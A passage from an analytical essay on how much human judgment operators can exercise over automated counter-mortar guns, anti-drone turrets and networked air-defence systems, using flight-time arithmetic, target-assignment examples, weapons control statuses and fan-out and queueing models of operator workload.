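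Drones are harder than mortar bombs to distinguish from crewed aircraft. The Phalanx sorts targets partly by speed, and a mortar bomb at 200 metres a second moves much faster than a helicopter at about 70. A propeller-driven attack drone flies at about 50, so a minimum speed low enough to include it would also include helicopters and light aircraft. The defence then depends more on its air picture and on the operator, who has to identify the object by its shape. Both Phalanx and Patriot have fired on friendly aircraft.

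The operator of a gun that intercepts one round a week goes days without having to make a decision, then has only a few seconds to make one, which makes automation bias more likely.

### How many seconds are left

A mortar bomb's flight time limits how long the defence has to respond. Without air resistance, a bomb fired at *v* = 200 metres a second and an angle *θ* of 60 degrees would stay in the air for 2*v* sin *θ* / *g*, or about 35 seconds, where gravity *g* is 9.81 metres per second squared. It would climb to roughly 1,500 metres and travel a distance of *v*² sin 2*θ* / *g*, or about 3.5 kilometres. Air resistance makes real flights somewhat shorter in both distance and time.

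Suppose the gun stands where the bomb will land. The bomb comes within two kilometres of the gun about 14 seconds before impact. The shells take around two seconds to travel that far, so to use its full range the gun must start firing about 20 seconds after the mortar does. The bomb should explode at least 500 metres from the gun, and it passes that point less than three seconds before impact. A three-second burst of fire therefore has to start within 29 seconds of the mortar firing.

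The times for detection and tracking are assumptions, because the army does not publish them. Five seconds for each seems reasonable.

| Seconds after firing | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The mortar fires |
| 5 | Radar detects the bomb (assumed) |
| 10 | Software has a track, an impact point and a clear line of fire (assumed) |
| 20 | The gun must fire now to meet the bomb at two kilometres |
| 29 | Last useful moment to start a burst |
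| 35 | Impact |

The operator has ten seconds if the gun is to use its whole range, and 19 at most. The gun can usefully start a burst only in the nine seconds between those limits, so an operator who takes 15 seconds uses up five of them and loses most chances of a second burst if the first misses.

Ten seconds is enough to glance at a picture and confirm that it shows no helicopter. But a mortar team can come closer and use a smaller charge. A bomb fired at the same angle from 1.5 kilometres leaves the barrel at about 130 metres a second and lands after 23 seconds. With the same assumptions, the last useful moment to fire comes 15 seconds after launch, which leaves the operator five seconds to decide. Most people would spend those five seconds noticing the alarm and finding the right track. Approval mode is therefore workable against the distant mortar but close to a formality against the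 near one, even with a single bomb in the air. Faster tracking would help more than a faster operator, because each second the software saves gives the operator another second to decide.

A large attack drone may give the operator more time than a mortar bomb does, because radar can pick it up much earlier. If a drone flying at 300 kilometres an hour is detected at 20 kilometres, the operator has four minutes to establish what it is. Only the final shot is rushed. The drone covers the last kilometre in 12 seconds, so a gun with a range of one kilometre has about as long to hit it as C-RAM has to hit a bomb. The operator does not get this extra time when a small drone comes over a hedge.

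### Drones sent after mortar teams

A counter-mortar drone may replace the gun by intercepting the round in the air. It may instead fly to the firing point and watch or attack the people there, who may include civilians.

Phalanx guns, not drones, intercepted the rounds in the C-RAM network that Bloodsworth describes. Intercepting a mortar bomb with a drone would be hard. A drone climbing at 80 metres a second towards a bomb falling at 200 closes the distance at 280 metres a second, so a timing error of a hundredth of a second displaces the meeting point by nearly three metres. The gun can compensate for its errors by firing 225 shells, but a drone gets one attempt. The drone would also need about six seconds to climb 500 metres. Using drones to intercept mortar bombs is best treated as a proposal until an army publishes a test.

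American forces sent drones to firing points from the start. Bloodsworth's diagram shows launch locations going to a network that includes Predator, Shadow, Hunter and ScanEagle drones. He reports that in September 2005 C-RAM supported an attack on two mortar teams in which 11 people were killed and five captured. Someone must have gone there on foot to capture them. The attack may be connected with one in DVIDS's *Insurgent Attack* (2005), a video notice from the US military's media service. On 5 September that year, a Predator flew to the point from which someone had fired a 60-millimetre mortar at Balad Air Base. It followed a man from there, and the engagement ended with a Hellfire missile.

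People flew these drones remotely and chose their targets. Only the calculation of where they should look was automated. Predators armed with Hellfire missiles were used against mortar teams. The Hunter carried a smaller guided bomb called Viper Strike, but DVIDS's *They're not pretty, but they're plenty busy* reports only two strikes with it up to that point, and the one it describes hit people laying a roadside bomb. Bloodsworth lists the Shadow among the sensors that bases added, so it was used for surveillance.

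#### Who is standing at the launch point

A correct launch point establishes where and when a weapon fired, but the drone arrives later. If the drone takes three minutes and the mortar team walks away at 1.5 metres a second, its members could be anywhere within 270 metres of the launch point, an area of about 0.23 square kilometres. In a city with 10,000 inhabitants per square kilometre, about 2,300 people live in that area, while the mortar team has perhaps four members. If the team has a car, the area is many times larger.

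The people at the exact launch point may also not be the attackers. Neighbours come to see what happened, and a family may live in the yard the team fired from. Bloodsworth notes that attackers can fire rockets remotely or with a delay, so the site may have been empty at launch. The calculated point is also only an estimate, because radar detects the bomb only once it has risen and the software has to extend its path back down to the ground.

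Unbroken observation links a person to the weapon, and the American accounts differ considerably in how much of it they describe. The best evidence comes from Basra in 2008, where an aircraft observed a team firing. The U.S. Air Force's *UAV destroys mortar position, kills 6* (2008) says that the coalition positively identified the group as an active mortar team before a drone struck. DVIDS (2008) describes an attack in Baghdad the same month in which observers saw men setting up mortars before a crewed helicopter killed them. At Balad in July 2007, according to DefenceTalk's *Predator Soars to Record Numbers of Sorties* (2007), a Predator's crew watched men who had tried to shell the base and confirmed what they saw with a controller on the ground before receiving the order to strike the men's car.

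The evidence was weaker when the aircraft arrived after the launch. In December 2007 a helicopter team investigating a "possible point of origin" near Arab Jabour noticed a suspicious silver van. According to DVIDS's *Air weapons team takes out mortar threat* (2007), the van was carrying mortars. The crew may have had good reason to suspect it, but the radar could not have provided that reason, because it located only the launch point. A Marine officer in the U.S. Air Force's *Predator provides close air support to embattled Marines in Iraq* describes a sounder sequence, in which a drone's video showed what appeared to be the launch point and the Marines used it to investigate the site and confirm the enemy position before they attacked.

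These reports all come from the American military or repeat its releases, and they describe successes. A drone that found an empty field would rarely make the news, and if one followed the wrong man, the mistake might never be discovered. The reports show that the method was used and could work, but not how often it killed the wrong people.

Time pressure is much lower for a Predator than for the gun. A Predator can circle for hours, so the crew can wait for a better view or call someone on the ground. The main risk of waiting is that the team may escape. The accounts also mention several people, including a crew and a controller, for a single target, which is nearly the opposite of one operator monitoring many weapons.

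The base commander can respond faster by firing artillery or mortars straight back at the launch point. A shell that lands within a minute may hit the attackers before they leave, but nobody will have checked who else is there. The test office says that C-RAM gives the commander the launch location so that he can choose a lethal or non-lethal response. Sending a drone only to observe would be a sensible non-lethal response.

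### Sky Sentinel and the Brave1 turret

Drones have created a demand for cheap guns as well as expensive ones. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s New AI-Powered Turret—Sky Sentinel—Is Already Shooting Down Russia’s Fastest Drones* reports that Russia launched more than 63,000 attack drones at Ukraine in the first nine months of 2026. That is about 230 a day, more than Ukraine has missiles to shoot down. Sky Sentinel, a Ukrainian turret with a heavy machine gun, costs about $150,000. A jet-powered Russian drone costs about the same, between $100,000 and $200,000, but the turret can be used repeatedly.

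Radar first gives the turret a direction to search. The turret's camera then finds the drone, and the software tracks it, works out its speed and path, allows for wind and calculates how far ahead to aim. People are worst at this last step. A bullet takes more than a second to cover a kilometre, and in one second a drone flying at 300 kilometres an hour moves 83 metres. LB.ua, a Ukrainian news site, quotes a soldier who says that the turret computes the aiming point to within a metre in a fraction of a second, which he considers practically impossible for a person. He is surely right, and leaving the aiming to software involves no loss of human judgment.

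It is less clear what the operator still decides. According to UNITED24 Media, the operator "simply monitors the system" while the turret aims. Serowik (2026), a US Army colonel, writes in *Sky Sentinel* that the turret detects, tracks and engages drones autonomously. Both descriptions suggest veto mode, but neither rules out that the operator must press a button before each burst.

The evidence that the turret works has improved quickly. In May 2025 it was in early combat testing. In August 2026 Ukraine's General Staff praised its results, but according to LB.ua those results came from training. In October, NV's *How Ukrainian AI-guided robotic turrets down Russian jet drones with shrapnel clouds* (2026) reported that at least 12 turrets were in place across Kyiv, with eight more planned for the surrounding region, and that an Air Force spokesman had confirmed that such turrets were shooting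 down jet-powered drones. This official report of combat use is stronger evidence than a manufacturer's advertising, but it comes from a country at war and doesn't include the number of drones hit or missed.

Other figures come from people with an interest in selling the turret or raising money for it. The developers estimate that a city needs 10 to 30 turrets. The fundraising platform UNITED24, which helped to pay for a batch in the Sumy region, repeats a claim that the turret can shoot down a cruise missile within its range. Soldiers there said only that they planned to test it on missiles. Serowik lists short range and bad weather among the turret's limits.

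Hitting the right target over a city can still hurt people on the ground. Anatoliy Khrapchynskyi, a reserve officer whom NV interviewed, warned that the warhead of a falling drone may explode at the height of people's windows. An operator with 12 seconds cannot work out where the wreckage will land, so residents' safety depends mostly on the earlier decision about where to put the turret. Khrapchynskyi said that the turrets stand close to critical infrastructure. Drones target these sites, and people often live near them.

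Ukrainian units at the front use a second turret, from the government's defence-technology programme Brave1. Censor.NET's *AI turret for intercepting enemy drones has seen combat use* reports an announcement by the defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, who said that more than ten units were using the turret and showed video of it in action. The turret detects and tracks a drone and calculates its path by itself, and the operator confirms with one press of a button. It can also destroy drones that are controlled through an optical fibre and so are not affected by electronic jamming.

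One button can be enough for a real decision if the operator has already watched the track for half a minute and knows that no friendly drone is nearby. If the button lights up as the drone appears, the operator has little time to judge the target, and the press mostly shows that they were alert. A mistake at the front usually means losing a friendly drone, which most commanders find acceptable, and this is one reason the design may suit front-line use well.

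### Bullfrog and its competitors

With the US Marines' Bullfrog, too, software finds a target and an operator is asked to approve it. The Marines want to mount it on their light air-defence vehicles, and the first contract, for a prototype, is worth $6.2 million. TechSpot reports that the US Army and Navy are already deploying versions of it, but does not describe it shooting down a drone in combat.

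A drone flying at 300 kilometres an hour crosses Bullfrog's 800-metre range in less than ten seconds. The gun's maker says a kill can cost as little as $10. The gun fires up to 850 rounds a minute, or about 14 a second, so at a dollar a cartridge, $10 pays for about 0.7 seconds of fire. A $10 kill therefore requires the gun to hit almost at once, which may happen in good conditions on a firing range but is unlikely to be the average against a drone that swerves.

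The makers of Edda, a portable turret that the Pentagon is testing against drone swarms, told Shephard that an engagement can cost as little as $7. They also said the turret had completed a large number of tests, but they could not disclose any details, so the price remains a marketing claim until someone publishes those tests.

### Interceptor drones under one operator

UNITED24 Media lists interceptor drones as another layer of Ukraine's defence, alongside missiles, aircraft and mobile gun teams. Unlike a bullet, an interceptor drone can be called back, which favours human judgment. If an attack drone is ten kilometres away and approaching at 180 kilometres an hour, an interceptor flying straight at it at 300 kilometres an hour will meet it after 75 seconds. The operator can receive better pictures as the interceptor gets closer, and can call off the interception near the end.

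The advantage shrinks when one person supervises many interceptors. With ten in the air at once, the operator has an average of only 7.5 of the 75 seconds for each, and the useful pictures may all arrive in the last few seconds. Software can do some of the work. The *Forward Area Air Defense Command and Control FAAD C-RAM C2 Data Sheet*, a manufacturer's brochure, describes a function that steers interceptors around friendly aircraft. The function protects only aircraft that the network has already identified as friendly.

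SIPRI's survey describes a 2016 trial in which a single operator supervised 13 unmanned American boats as they identified, surrounded and harassed a mock enemy vessel. The trial shows that one person can watch a group of boats manoeuvre, but it did not test whether that person could also approve 13 attacks, because the boats did not have to destroy anything. All the swarms in the survey were still in development or demonstration, and SIPRI found very little detail about how their operators controlled them.

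Planners assume that as a swarm grows, people will direct it as a whole. An operator might then order the interceptors to clear an area of sky and let them divide the targets among themselves. That could work over a battlefield where everything in the area is hostile, but the operator would have approved only the task and might never have looked at half of the objects destroyed. SIPRI also cites a suggestion by Paul Scharre, an analyst of autonomous weapons, that several people could divide the duties, with one of them approving high-risk actions. This arrangement is better for human judgment, but it gives up some of the staff savings that made the swarm attractive.

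### When a drone gun can aim at people

Sky Sentinel can carry the 12.7-millimetre Browning, a machine gun that armies have long used against people and vehicles, and the Super aEgis II fires the same calibre. The barrel, motors and thermal camera of an air-defence turret like Sky Sentinel can also be used against targets on the ground. Such a turret differs from a gun built to target people mainly in what its software recognises, and the Korean guns could pick out a person by heat and movement more than a decade ago.

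Khrapchynskyi told NV that the turrets in Kyiv fire only into the air, at moving targets. A mechanical stop that kept the barrel above a certain angle would be a stronger guarantee than this practice, because no software update could remove it. But attack drones descend as they approach, and the small ones at the front may fly at head height, so a gun that could not point low would miss many of them.

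An army that wants to prevent its anti-drone guns from firing at people has to rely on software and procedure. TechSpot saw no safeguard in the maker's footage of Bullfrog that would stop the gun from identifying people as targets. An operator who has confirmed two hundred drones with the same button will probably have learned to press it quickly. If a person then appears on the same screen in the same coloured frame, that habit will favour firing, even though the decision now depends on information the camera cannot show. Requiring a separate lock and a second person's approval for any target on the ground would at least interrupt the habit. These steps would also delay firing, but there is usually time for that when the target is a person on foot rather than a drone.

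## How networked defences divide decisions between software and commander

The turrets described so far mostly find targets with their own cameras, sometimes after a radar has given them a direction. On a larger base, a network joins many sensors and weapons, so a gun can fire at an object that only a distant radar has detected. Software then handles more of the steps between detection and firing, and commanders must make more decisions in advance.

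Two American networks have the most public documentation. FAAD C2 (Forward Area Air Defense Command and Control) runs short-range defences, and IBCS (Integrated Battle Command System) joins larger ones such as Patriot. Northrop Grumman makes both, and most descriptions of them come from the company or repeat its announcements. One exception, the U.S. Army handbook entry *Forward Area Air Defense Command and Control (FAAD C2)*, confirms that the system distributes live tracks and provides command and control for C-RAM. Another arms company, Anduril, advertises its decision-support product, Lattice, by promising that users will "move with machine speed". *Meaningful Human Command* quotes this phrase, which does not show where a person could step in.

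### One track through the network

Suppose a drone approaches a base and two radars report it. Software must decide whether the reports concern one object or two. A common method is to predict where each tracked object should be by now and check whether the new report is close enough to that position. If it is, the software merges the measurements, giving more weight to the more precise one.

Suppose radar A measures the drone's distance from the control room as 4,000 metres, with a typical error of 20 metres, and radar B measures it as 4,030 metres, with a typical error of 10. If each measurement is weighted by 1/*σ*², where *σ* is its typical error, B's gets four times the weight of A's. The merged distance is (4,000 + 4 × 4,030) / 5 = 4,024 metres, and its typical error falls to about nine metres.

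The gain depends on both radars having detected the same object. If A detected a friendly helicopter and B a drone beside it, the merged track describes an object that does not exist. The software may then label the whole track friendly because of the helicopter's radio reply. When the two aircraft separate, the software can leave that label on the drone and open a new, unidentified track for the helicopter.

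The next step is to identify the object. The U.S. Army's air-defence manual (2020) distinguishes positive identification, which is based on observed features such as appearance or a radio reply, from procedural identification, which is based on whether the object is flying where and when friendly aircraft should. Commanders also publish criteria for declaring an object hostile. An aircraft may meet them by appearing to prepare an attack or by failing to give the right code, and a drone may meet them by watching a friendly site, even if it belongs to a journalist.

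Software then estimates what the object is heading for and when it will arrive, and pairs it with a weapon. Shephard Media's *IAMD Battle Command System in new test* describes an IBCS trial in which a target drone flew too low for the Patriot radar to detect. The software used merged tracks from smaller Sentinel radars to calculate an interception, and the operator ordered the launch of one missile. The network helped, since a Patriot battery relying on its own radar could not have engaged the drone. But an operator who doubted the track could not have checked it against the Patriot radar.

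Defense.info's *IBCS at the Crossroads* (2026) credits IBCS with 32 successes out of 32 by one count and 41 out of 41 by another. These results are good evidence that the network can direct missiles onto targets, but weak evidence about the crew's judgment. In the trial that Shephard Media describes, an operator who approved every suggestion would have had a perfect score. A test of judgment would have to include tracks that the crew should refuse to engage.

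At this point the network either needs authority to fire or already has it. The U.S. Army calls control centralised when a unit needs a higher headquarters' permission for each engagement, and decentralised when headquarters watches and intervenes only by exception. This resembles the difference between approval mode and veto mode, but it concerns two levels of command, so a unit that needs no permission from headquarters may still require its own operator to approve each shot. C-RAM engagements cannot wait for headquarters, so the Army's manual delegates them to the lowest level that the rules establish.

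### Two guns and three threats

Assigning weapons also determines which targets the defence does not fire at. Suppose three attack drones approach a base with two guns, and each gun has time for one burst. The commander has given each defended place a value, and software estimates each gun's chance of a hit.

| Drone heading for | Value of the place | North gun's chance | South gun's chance |
|---|---|---|---|
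| Barracks | 10 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Fuel store | 6 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Vehicle park | 3 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

The value a shot can be expected to save is the value under threat multiplied by the chance of a hit. If the south gun fires at the barracks drone and the north gun at the fuel-store drone, the expected total is 7 + 4.2 = 11.2. This is more than the obvious plan saves, which is to use the better gun against the worst threat. Under that plan, the north gun fires at the barracks drone and saves 8, and the south gun's best remaining shot, at the vehicle-park drone, adds 1.8, for a total of 9.8.

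The second plan scores higher, but it lowers the chance of protecting the barracks from 80 to 70 per cent to protect the fuel. An operator who sees only "south gun, drone 1; north gun, drone 2; approve?" would accept that extra risk to sleeping soldiers without knowing it. The plan also lets the third drone through. If the commander had valued the barracks at more than 17.5, the best plan would have been to fire both guns at the first drone and neither at the others. The value someone entered for the barracks days earlier may therefore affect the outcome more than the operator's approval does.

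If each gun is assigned one drone, two guns and three drones allow nine plans. Ten guns and twenty drones allow 20¹⁰, or about ten trillion, which is too many to compare by hand. Defense Daily reported Northrop Grumman's account of a test in which FAAD C2 connected eight sensors and six weapons against a combined attack by drones and rockets, artillery or mortars. The company has since added planning software that can produce engagement plans in under a quarter of a second, a spokesperson told Breaking Defense (2024). If software replans that often, the plan may change before the operator has finished reading it. Designers can freeze the display, but then the operator approves an old plan. If they let it update, the operator may approve a plan they have not read.

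The order of the list also matters, because people tend to start at the top and under pressure may never reach a doubtful track at the bottom that might need the most thought. Northrop Grumman's *Forward Area Air Defense (FAAD)* advertises C-RAM, short-range air defence and counter-drone work on a single screen. That saves the operator from watching three screens, but it also puts mortar rounds that need only a glance beside aircraft that the operator must investigate. A better display would separate them and show the evidence for each identity and what the recommended plan leaves undefended.

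### Limits set before an attack

The commander can shape all of these decisions before any drone appears. US air-defence units receive sectors of fire with left and right compass limits. The U.S. Air Force's *Point Defense of Air Bases* (2025), a non-authoritative advisory paper, explains that an air base may also have a defence zone with set procedures for aircraft to enter, leave and identify themselves. A commander can close parts of the zone to fire, for example along a helicopter route. The method of fire affects how fast a crew uses ammunition. The crew may shoot, check the result and shoot again only if necessary, or fire two missiles at once because there will be no time for a second attempt.

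For the invented base, an order might allow the two northern guns to fire from 02:00 to 02:15, between compass bearings of 40 and 110 degrees, at drones only, no lower than 30 metres above the ground, with at most 300 rounds each. Most of these limits hold even if the software misidentifies a target, for example by classifying a glider as a drone. The gun still cannot fire outside the sector, after 02:15 or beyond its 300 rounds. The "drones only" limit would not protect the glider, because it depends on the software identifying the target correctly.

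American forces also use three weapons control statuses, which commanders declare for a particular area and time:

- Under weapons hold, units may fire only in self-defence or on the order of a proper higher authority.
- Under weapons tight, the normal status, they may fire only at targets identified as hostile under the rules of engagement.
- Under weapons free, they may fire at anything not positively identified as friendly.

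Weapons tight and weapons free differ in how they treat unknown objects. Under weapons tight, a light aircraft with a broken radio can be attacked only if it meets one of the hostile criteria, but under weapons free its failure to reply is enough to permit an attack. Commanders can set different statuses for different weapons, areas or types of aircraft, so a base could be free to engage slow drones below 300 metres while holding fire on everything above that height.

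These statuses come from air defence. Weapons free would permit a gun at a fence to fire at anyone the system did not recognise as friendly. Armies make the same assumption when they treat everyone in a closed zone as an enemy. According to the U.S. Air Force paper, the exception for self-defence may or may not extend to defending others, depending on local instructions. An unmanned turret has nobody inside to defend, so its commander would have to decide beforehand whether an attack on the turret justifies shooting back.

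### Advance control directives

Kate Devitt, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, proposes in *Meaningful Human Command* that commanders record such decisions in an "advance control directive". She models it on the advance care directive, in which patients state what treatment they would want if they could no longer decide for themselves. The military version would govern a weapon during a set period when people cannot intervene. Devitt suggests nine kinds of content, including the weapon's capabilities and weaknesses, the terrain and weather it suits, the missions it may carry out, the commander's attitude to risk, who is responsible for what, and what records the machine must keep. Before signing, the commander would work with lawyers and engineers through possible engagements, using simulations that slow down fast events and speed up slow ones.

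Unlike an ordinary spoken order, the directive would leave a record that investigators could use after a wrongful engagement to establish whether the gun had exceeded its limits or the limits themselves were bad. Devitt argues only that an autonomous weapon ought to have such a document if its use is justified at all, and does not endorse any particular weapon.

Devitt acknowledges plenty of evidence that advance care directives in medicine fail to affect the outcomes that matter, because patients' conditions change quickly and it is very hard to discuss every possibility beforehand. She hopes for better results with machines, since a machine cannot alter or depart from what the commander authorised. That rigidity is also a weakness, because a doctor can notice that a directive was written with a different illness in mind, but a gun would keep following instructions written for a different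 situation.

Suppose the commander signs a directive on Monday that treats the field north of the fence as empty at night. On Wednesday shelling closes the main road, and families start crossing the field after dark. In Devitt's scheme, the machine compares what its sensors detect with the scenarios in the directive. This would reveal fog or a damaged camera, but not a closed road or a ceasefire. Those events change whether people in the field are likely to be a threat, which the sensors can't detect, so the gun could kill someone crossing the field while complying fully with its directive.

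It would help to give the directive a short expiry time and make one person responsible for cancelling it when the situation changes. Devitt expects armies to build up a library of directives, so that later ones take less work than the first. But a busy commander may reuse an old directive without checking whether its assumptions still hold.

### When two checks share one error

Armies often add a second check to guard against mistakes. If two checks each err once in 100 cases, and their errors are independent, both err in the same case once in 10,000. If the errors come from a false track that both checks rely on, the checks fail together, and the rate stays near one in 100.

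Even a small overlap between the two checks' errors makes it much more likely that both fail together. If a tenth of each check's errors come from a common source, those shared errors occur once in 1,000 cases. The remaining errors coincide by chance in slightly less than one case in 10,000. Both checks therefore fail in about eleven cases in 10,000, instead of the one expected if their errors were independent.

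A network makes this kind of overlap likely. An officer who looks at the operator's screen cannot tell from it that the software has merged two aircraft into one track. Patriot crews have fired on friendly aircraft that their system had misclassified. A false track can reach every gun on the network, whereas guns with separate sensors would seldom all receive the same one.

More sensors can correct errors too, provided they fail in different ways. *Meaningful Human Command* describes a sensor that reports a truck with 95 per cent confidence when the enemy has put out cardboard cut-outs of wheels. A second camera running the same recognition software would probably make the same mistake. A radar might not, but Devitt warns that a creative enemy can plant false evidence in several kinds of data. When an aircraft's identity is in doubt, the most useful second check may be a phone call to the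 nearest control tower, because the tower's information comes from outside the base's network.

### Delay and lost links

The operator sees even a correct picture after a delay. In Mobility Engineering Technology's *Killer Robots*, Robert Testa, who led work on remote weapons at the US Army's Picatinny Arsenal, gives a target of at most 250 milliseconds between an event and its appearance on the operator's screen. He contrasts drones, which fire one guided missile, with remote machine guns, which fire ten unguided bullets a second.

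Suppose someone raises their hands while such a gun is firing. If the picture takes a quarter of a second to reach the operator, the operator takes half a second to react, and the stop command takes another quarter of a second to reach the gun, the gun fires ten more bullets. Shorter bursts would reduce this number more than a slightly faster link would.

Testa also said his team could easily make existing remote guns aim and fire by themselves. The obstacles were military doctrine and sensors that gave little or no assurance about what the gun was engaging. A gun's behaviour when it loses contact is therefore largely a matter of choice.

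When an American air-defence unit loses all contact with headquarters, its commander takes full responsibility and continues under the existing rules, weapons control status and instructions. The army calls this "autonomous operations", although a person is still in charge. An unmanned turret that loses contact with its control room has no one present to take over, so someone must have chosen its default behaviour beforehand. If the default is to hold fire, attackers gain by hitting communications first, as they did at the Gaza fence. If the default is to keep the last status, and that was weapons free, the gun may go on firing at unknown objects after the emergency has passed.

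Expiry times limit the second danger. Under the order for the invented base, a gun that lost contact at 02:05 would still stop at 02:15. A sensible default would also depend on the target. A gun that lost contact could engage incoming shells for a few more minutes, but it could never engage a person.

The U.S. Army manual recommends four layers of communication (primary, alternate, contingency and emergency) and warns that a backup should not rely on the primary link. Links that share a route can also fail together, as when one digger cuts two cables in the same trench.

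### Stopping one gun or all of them

American air defenders have several orders for stopping fire, with easily confused names. "Cease fire" stops the firing sequence against one target but lets missiles already in flight continue. "Hold fire" is an emergency order to stop firing and also keep missiles in flight from hitting if possible, which cannot be done with bullets. "Engage hold" stops a Patriot or THAAD missile system in automatic mode from engaging a specified target. A commander can restrain every weapon in an area by declaring "weapons hold", though units may still fire in self-defence.

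Who may give these orders depends on local delegation. According to the U.S. Air Force paper, the area's air-defence commander can pass authority over control statuses and fire control orders down to the tactical level. An operator may therefore be able to stop one engagement but have no authority over the next gun along the fence. Guns that can hit people would be safer if anyone on shift could stop all of them but only a few people could restart them. The same rule would be riskier in a mortar attack, when one mistaken stop could leave the whole base undefended.

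A stop order also has to reach the gun. If the gun fires until it receives an order to stop, the operator cannot stop it once the link is lost. Engineers can instead have the control room send a permission signal every second, so that the gun stops firing if the signal is lost. An enemy can then stop the gun by jamming the signal, so this design suits a gun aimed at people better than one that intercepts shells. A switch on the turret is a useful last resort, but someone has to walk up to a live weapon to use it.

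### The 2015 tower test

In autumn 2015 the US Army tested remotely operated guard towers at Fort Bliss in Texas, during an exercise with about 9,000 participants. Defense One's *Army demos remote system for patrolling base camp perimeter* reports the army's claim that two soldiers in an operations centre could do the work of ten. The towers carried a heavy machine gun, a sniper rifle, and thermal and infrared cameras. They came in containers, and six soldiers could set one up in about an hour. Software could plot an enemy's position to help direct fire, but soldiers aimed and fired the weapons themselves, so they had more to do by hand and less automation to supervise than operators of the Korean sentry guns.

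The army claimed a saving of eight soldiers out of ten while the exercise was still running. According to Defense One, a perimeter weapon normally needs four to six soldiers working shifts of eight to twelve hours, so ten soldiers would keep about two weapons manned around the clock. If the two soldiers in the operations centre also worked twelve-hour shifts, the job would need four people a day, and the saving would be six soldiers. The battalion's commander wanted the freed soldiers for support missions, so they might be far from the fence when an attack began.

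The claim is about staffing, and the published account has no results on judgment. It gives no figures for wrongful engagements, missed threats or workload, and does not indicate that anyone staged an attack on several towers at once or cut a link. Testing oversight would have required sending both attackers and harmless people towards the fence, some at four in the morning, and counting the mistakes. Two soldiers can probably watch two towers on a quiet night, but whether they could deal with alarms at both depends on how long each judgment takes.

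## Calculating how many engagements one person can judge

How many guns one operator can oversee depends on how often each gun demands a judgment and how long a judgment takes. Robotics researchers combine these two times in fan-out, an estimate of how many machines one person can supervise. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, proposed an early version for robots that travel around obstacles. Neglect time is how long a robot keeps making acceptable progress after its user stops paying attention to it. Interaction time is how long the user then needs to get it working properly again. The formula is:

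fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

For a sentry gun, neglect time is roughly the quiet period between alarms, and interaction time is how long the operator takes to judge one. With 90 seconds of quiet and 15 seconds per judgment, fan-out is 90/15 + 1 = 7 guns. After judging one gun's alarm, the operator has 90 seconds to judge alarms from the other six before the first gun raises its next alarm.

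That schedule works only if the alarms come in turn, and it leaves the operator no time for anything else. Each gun needs 15 seconds in every 105, so seven guns bring utilisation, the share of an operator's time spent on tasks that demand action, to 100 per cent. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites several studies in which operators performed significantly worse above 70 per cent. Five guns would take this operator to 71 per cent, so by that rule the limit is four.

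Interaction time also tends to grow with the number of machines. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood divide this time into checking all the robots and choosing one, recalling what that robot was doing, solving its problem, and giving the command. Checking takes longer with more robots, and recalling takes longer when their situations differ. If each extra gun adds one second to every judgment, a judgment takes 19 seconds with five guns and 20 with six, and the formula then gives a limit of only five guns.

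Neglect time is hard to measure. Olsen and Wood first tried to measure it in advance, by placing a robot at random and timing how long it ran before it reached its goal or got stuck. The results were consistently too high, because real users stepped in early when they saw trouble ahead or did not trust the robot. An operator who distrusts a gun will likewise check its camera without waiting for an alarm. A commander should want these checks, but they lower fan-out.

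Researchers still use the formula to choose fleet sizes. In *FleetScape* (2026), a study of one person supervising many drones, each drone needed attention about every 263 seconds. Half of these interactions were take-offs, which needed about five seconds each. Taking manual control needed 38 seconds, and replanning a route needed 51. These times give a fan-out of nine to twelve drones, but the average does not show how much the tasks differ. The same would be true at a fence, where an operator may dismiss a fox in two seconds but need a minute to judge a person. Perkins (2025), in *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams*, concludes that older fan-out models are too optimistic, partly because their variables do not separate what the robot can do from how the person behaves.

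Fan-out has a more basic flaw as a guide to oversight, because it rises as machines need less attention. If a gun in fully automatic mode needs attention only every two hours, the formula gives 481 guns per operator, even if the operator judges no targets. The calculation is useful for oversight only if interaction time includes judging every target.

### Adding the time spent waiting

Cummings and Mitchell corrected the formula for the time a machine spends waiting for its operator:

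fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

A machine may wait while the operator works out what to do about it, and this wait counts as part of interaction time. It may also wait in a queue while the operator deals with another machine, or because the operator has not noticed that it needs help. If queueing and inattention add 15 seconds, the fan-out falls from seven to 90/30 + 1 = 4. If they add 30 seconds, it falls to three.

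Cummings and Mitchell applied the correction to data from a simulation in which 12 people each supervised four attack drones. It cut estimated capacity by 36 to 67 per cent. Delays from unnoticed problems averaged 264 seconds, compared with 35 seconds for delays from queues. The smallest cut, 36 per cent, came in a version of veto mode, where the software armed and fired the drones' weapons unless the operator stopped it within 30 seconds. These percentages are rough because only three people were tested at each level of automation, but they suggest that operators can still be slow to notice problems when automation handles the routine work.

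The corrected formula requires a waiting time, which depends on how many machines the operator has. The formula also still relies on averages. *Reverse to Advance* (2026), a paper on training robots, estimates that one person helping ten robots would be busy between 8.5 and 31 per cent of the time, depending on the task. According to the paper, these averages do not limit how many alerts can arrive at once or how long each one waits. It proposes queueing the alerts and pausing each robot until the person is free, but an operator at a base cannot pause an attacker.

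### A queue of alarms

Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, can estimate how long alarms wait. Suppose a base has twenty guns, each of which raises an alarm every ten minutes on average, and an operator who needs an average of 15 seconds to judge each alarm. On average, two alarms arrive each minute and require 30 seconds of work, so the operator's utilisation is 50 per cent. Fan-out would allow forty guns, because each needs 15 seconds of the operator's time in every 600.

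The simplest queue model, M/M/1, has one operator, alarms that arrive at random and judgments of random length. In this model, the chance that more than *t* seconds pass between an alarm and the operator's decision is exp(−(*μ* − *λ*)*t*), where *λ* is the number of alarms per second and *μ* is the number of judgments the operator completes per second while busy. For twenty guns, *λ* is 1/30 and *μ* is 1/15, so the difference is 1/30. The chance that a decision comes more than 30 seconds after the alarm is therefore exp(−1), or 37 per cent. With thirty guns, *λ* rises to 1/20, the difference falls to 1/60, and the chance rises to exp(−0.5), or 61 per cent.

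| Guns | Utilisation | Average time from alarm to decision | Decisions that take over 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25% | 20 seconds | 22% |
| 20 | 50% | 30 seconds | 37% |
| 30 | 75% | 60 seconds | 61% |
| 36 | 90% | 150 seconds | 82% |

With forty guns, alarms arrive on average as fast as the operator can judge them. Because they arrive irregularly, the operator falls behind during busy periods and cannot recover the time spent idle during quiet ones, so the backlog grows without limit.

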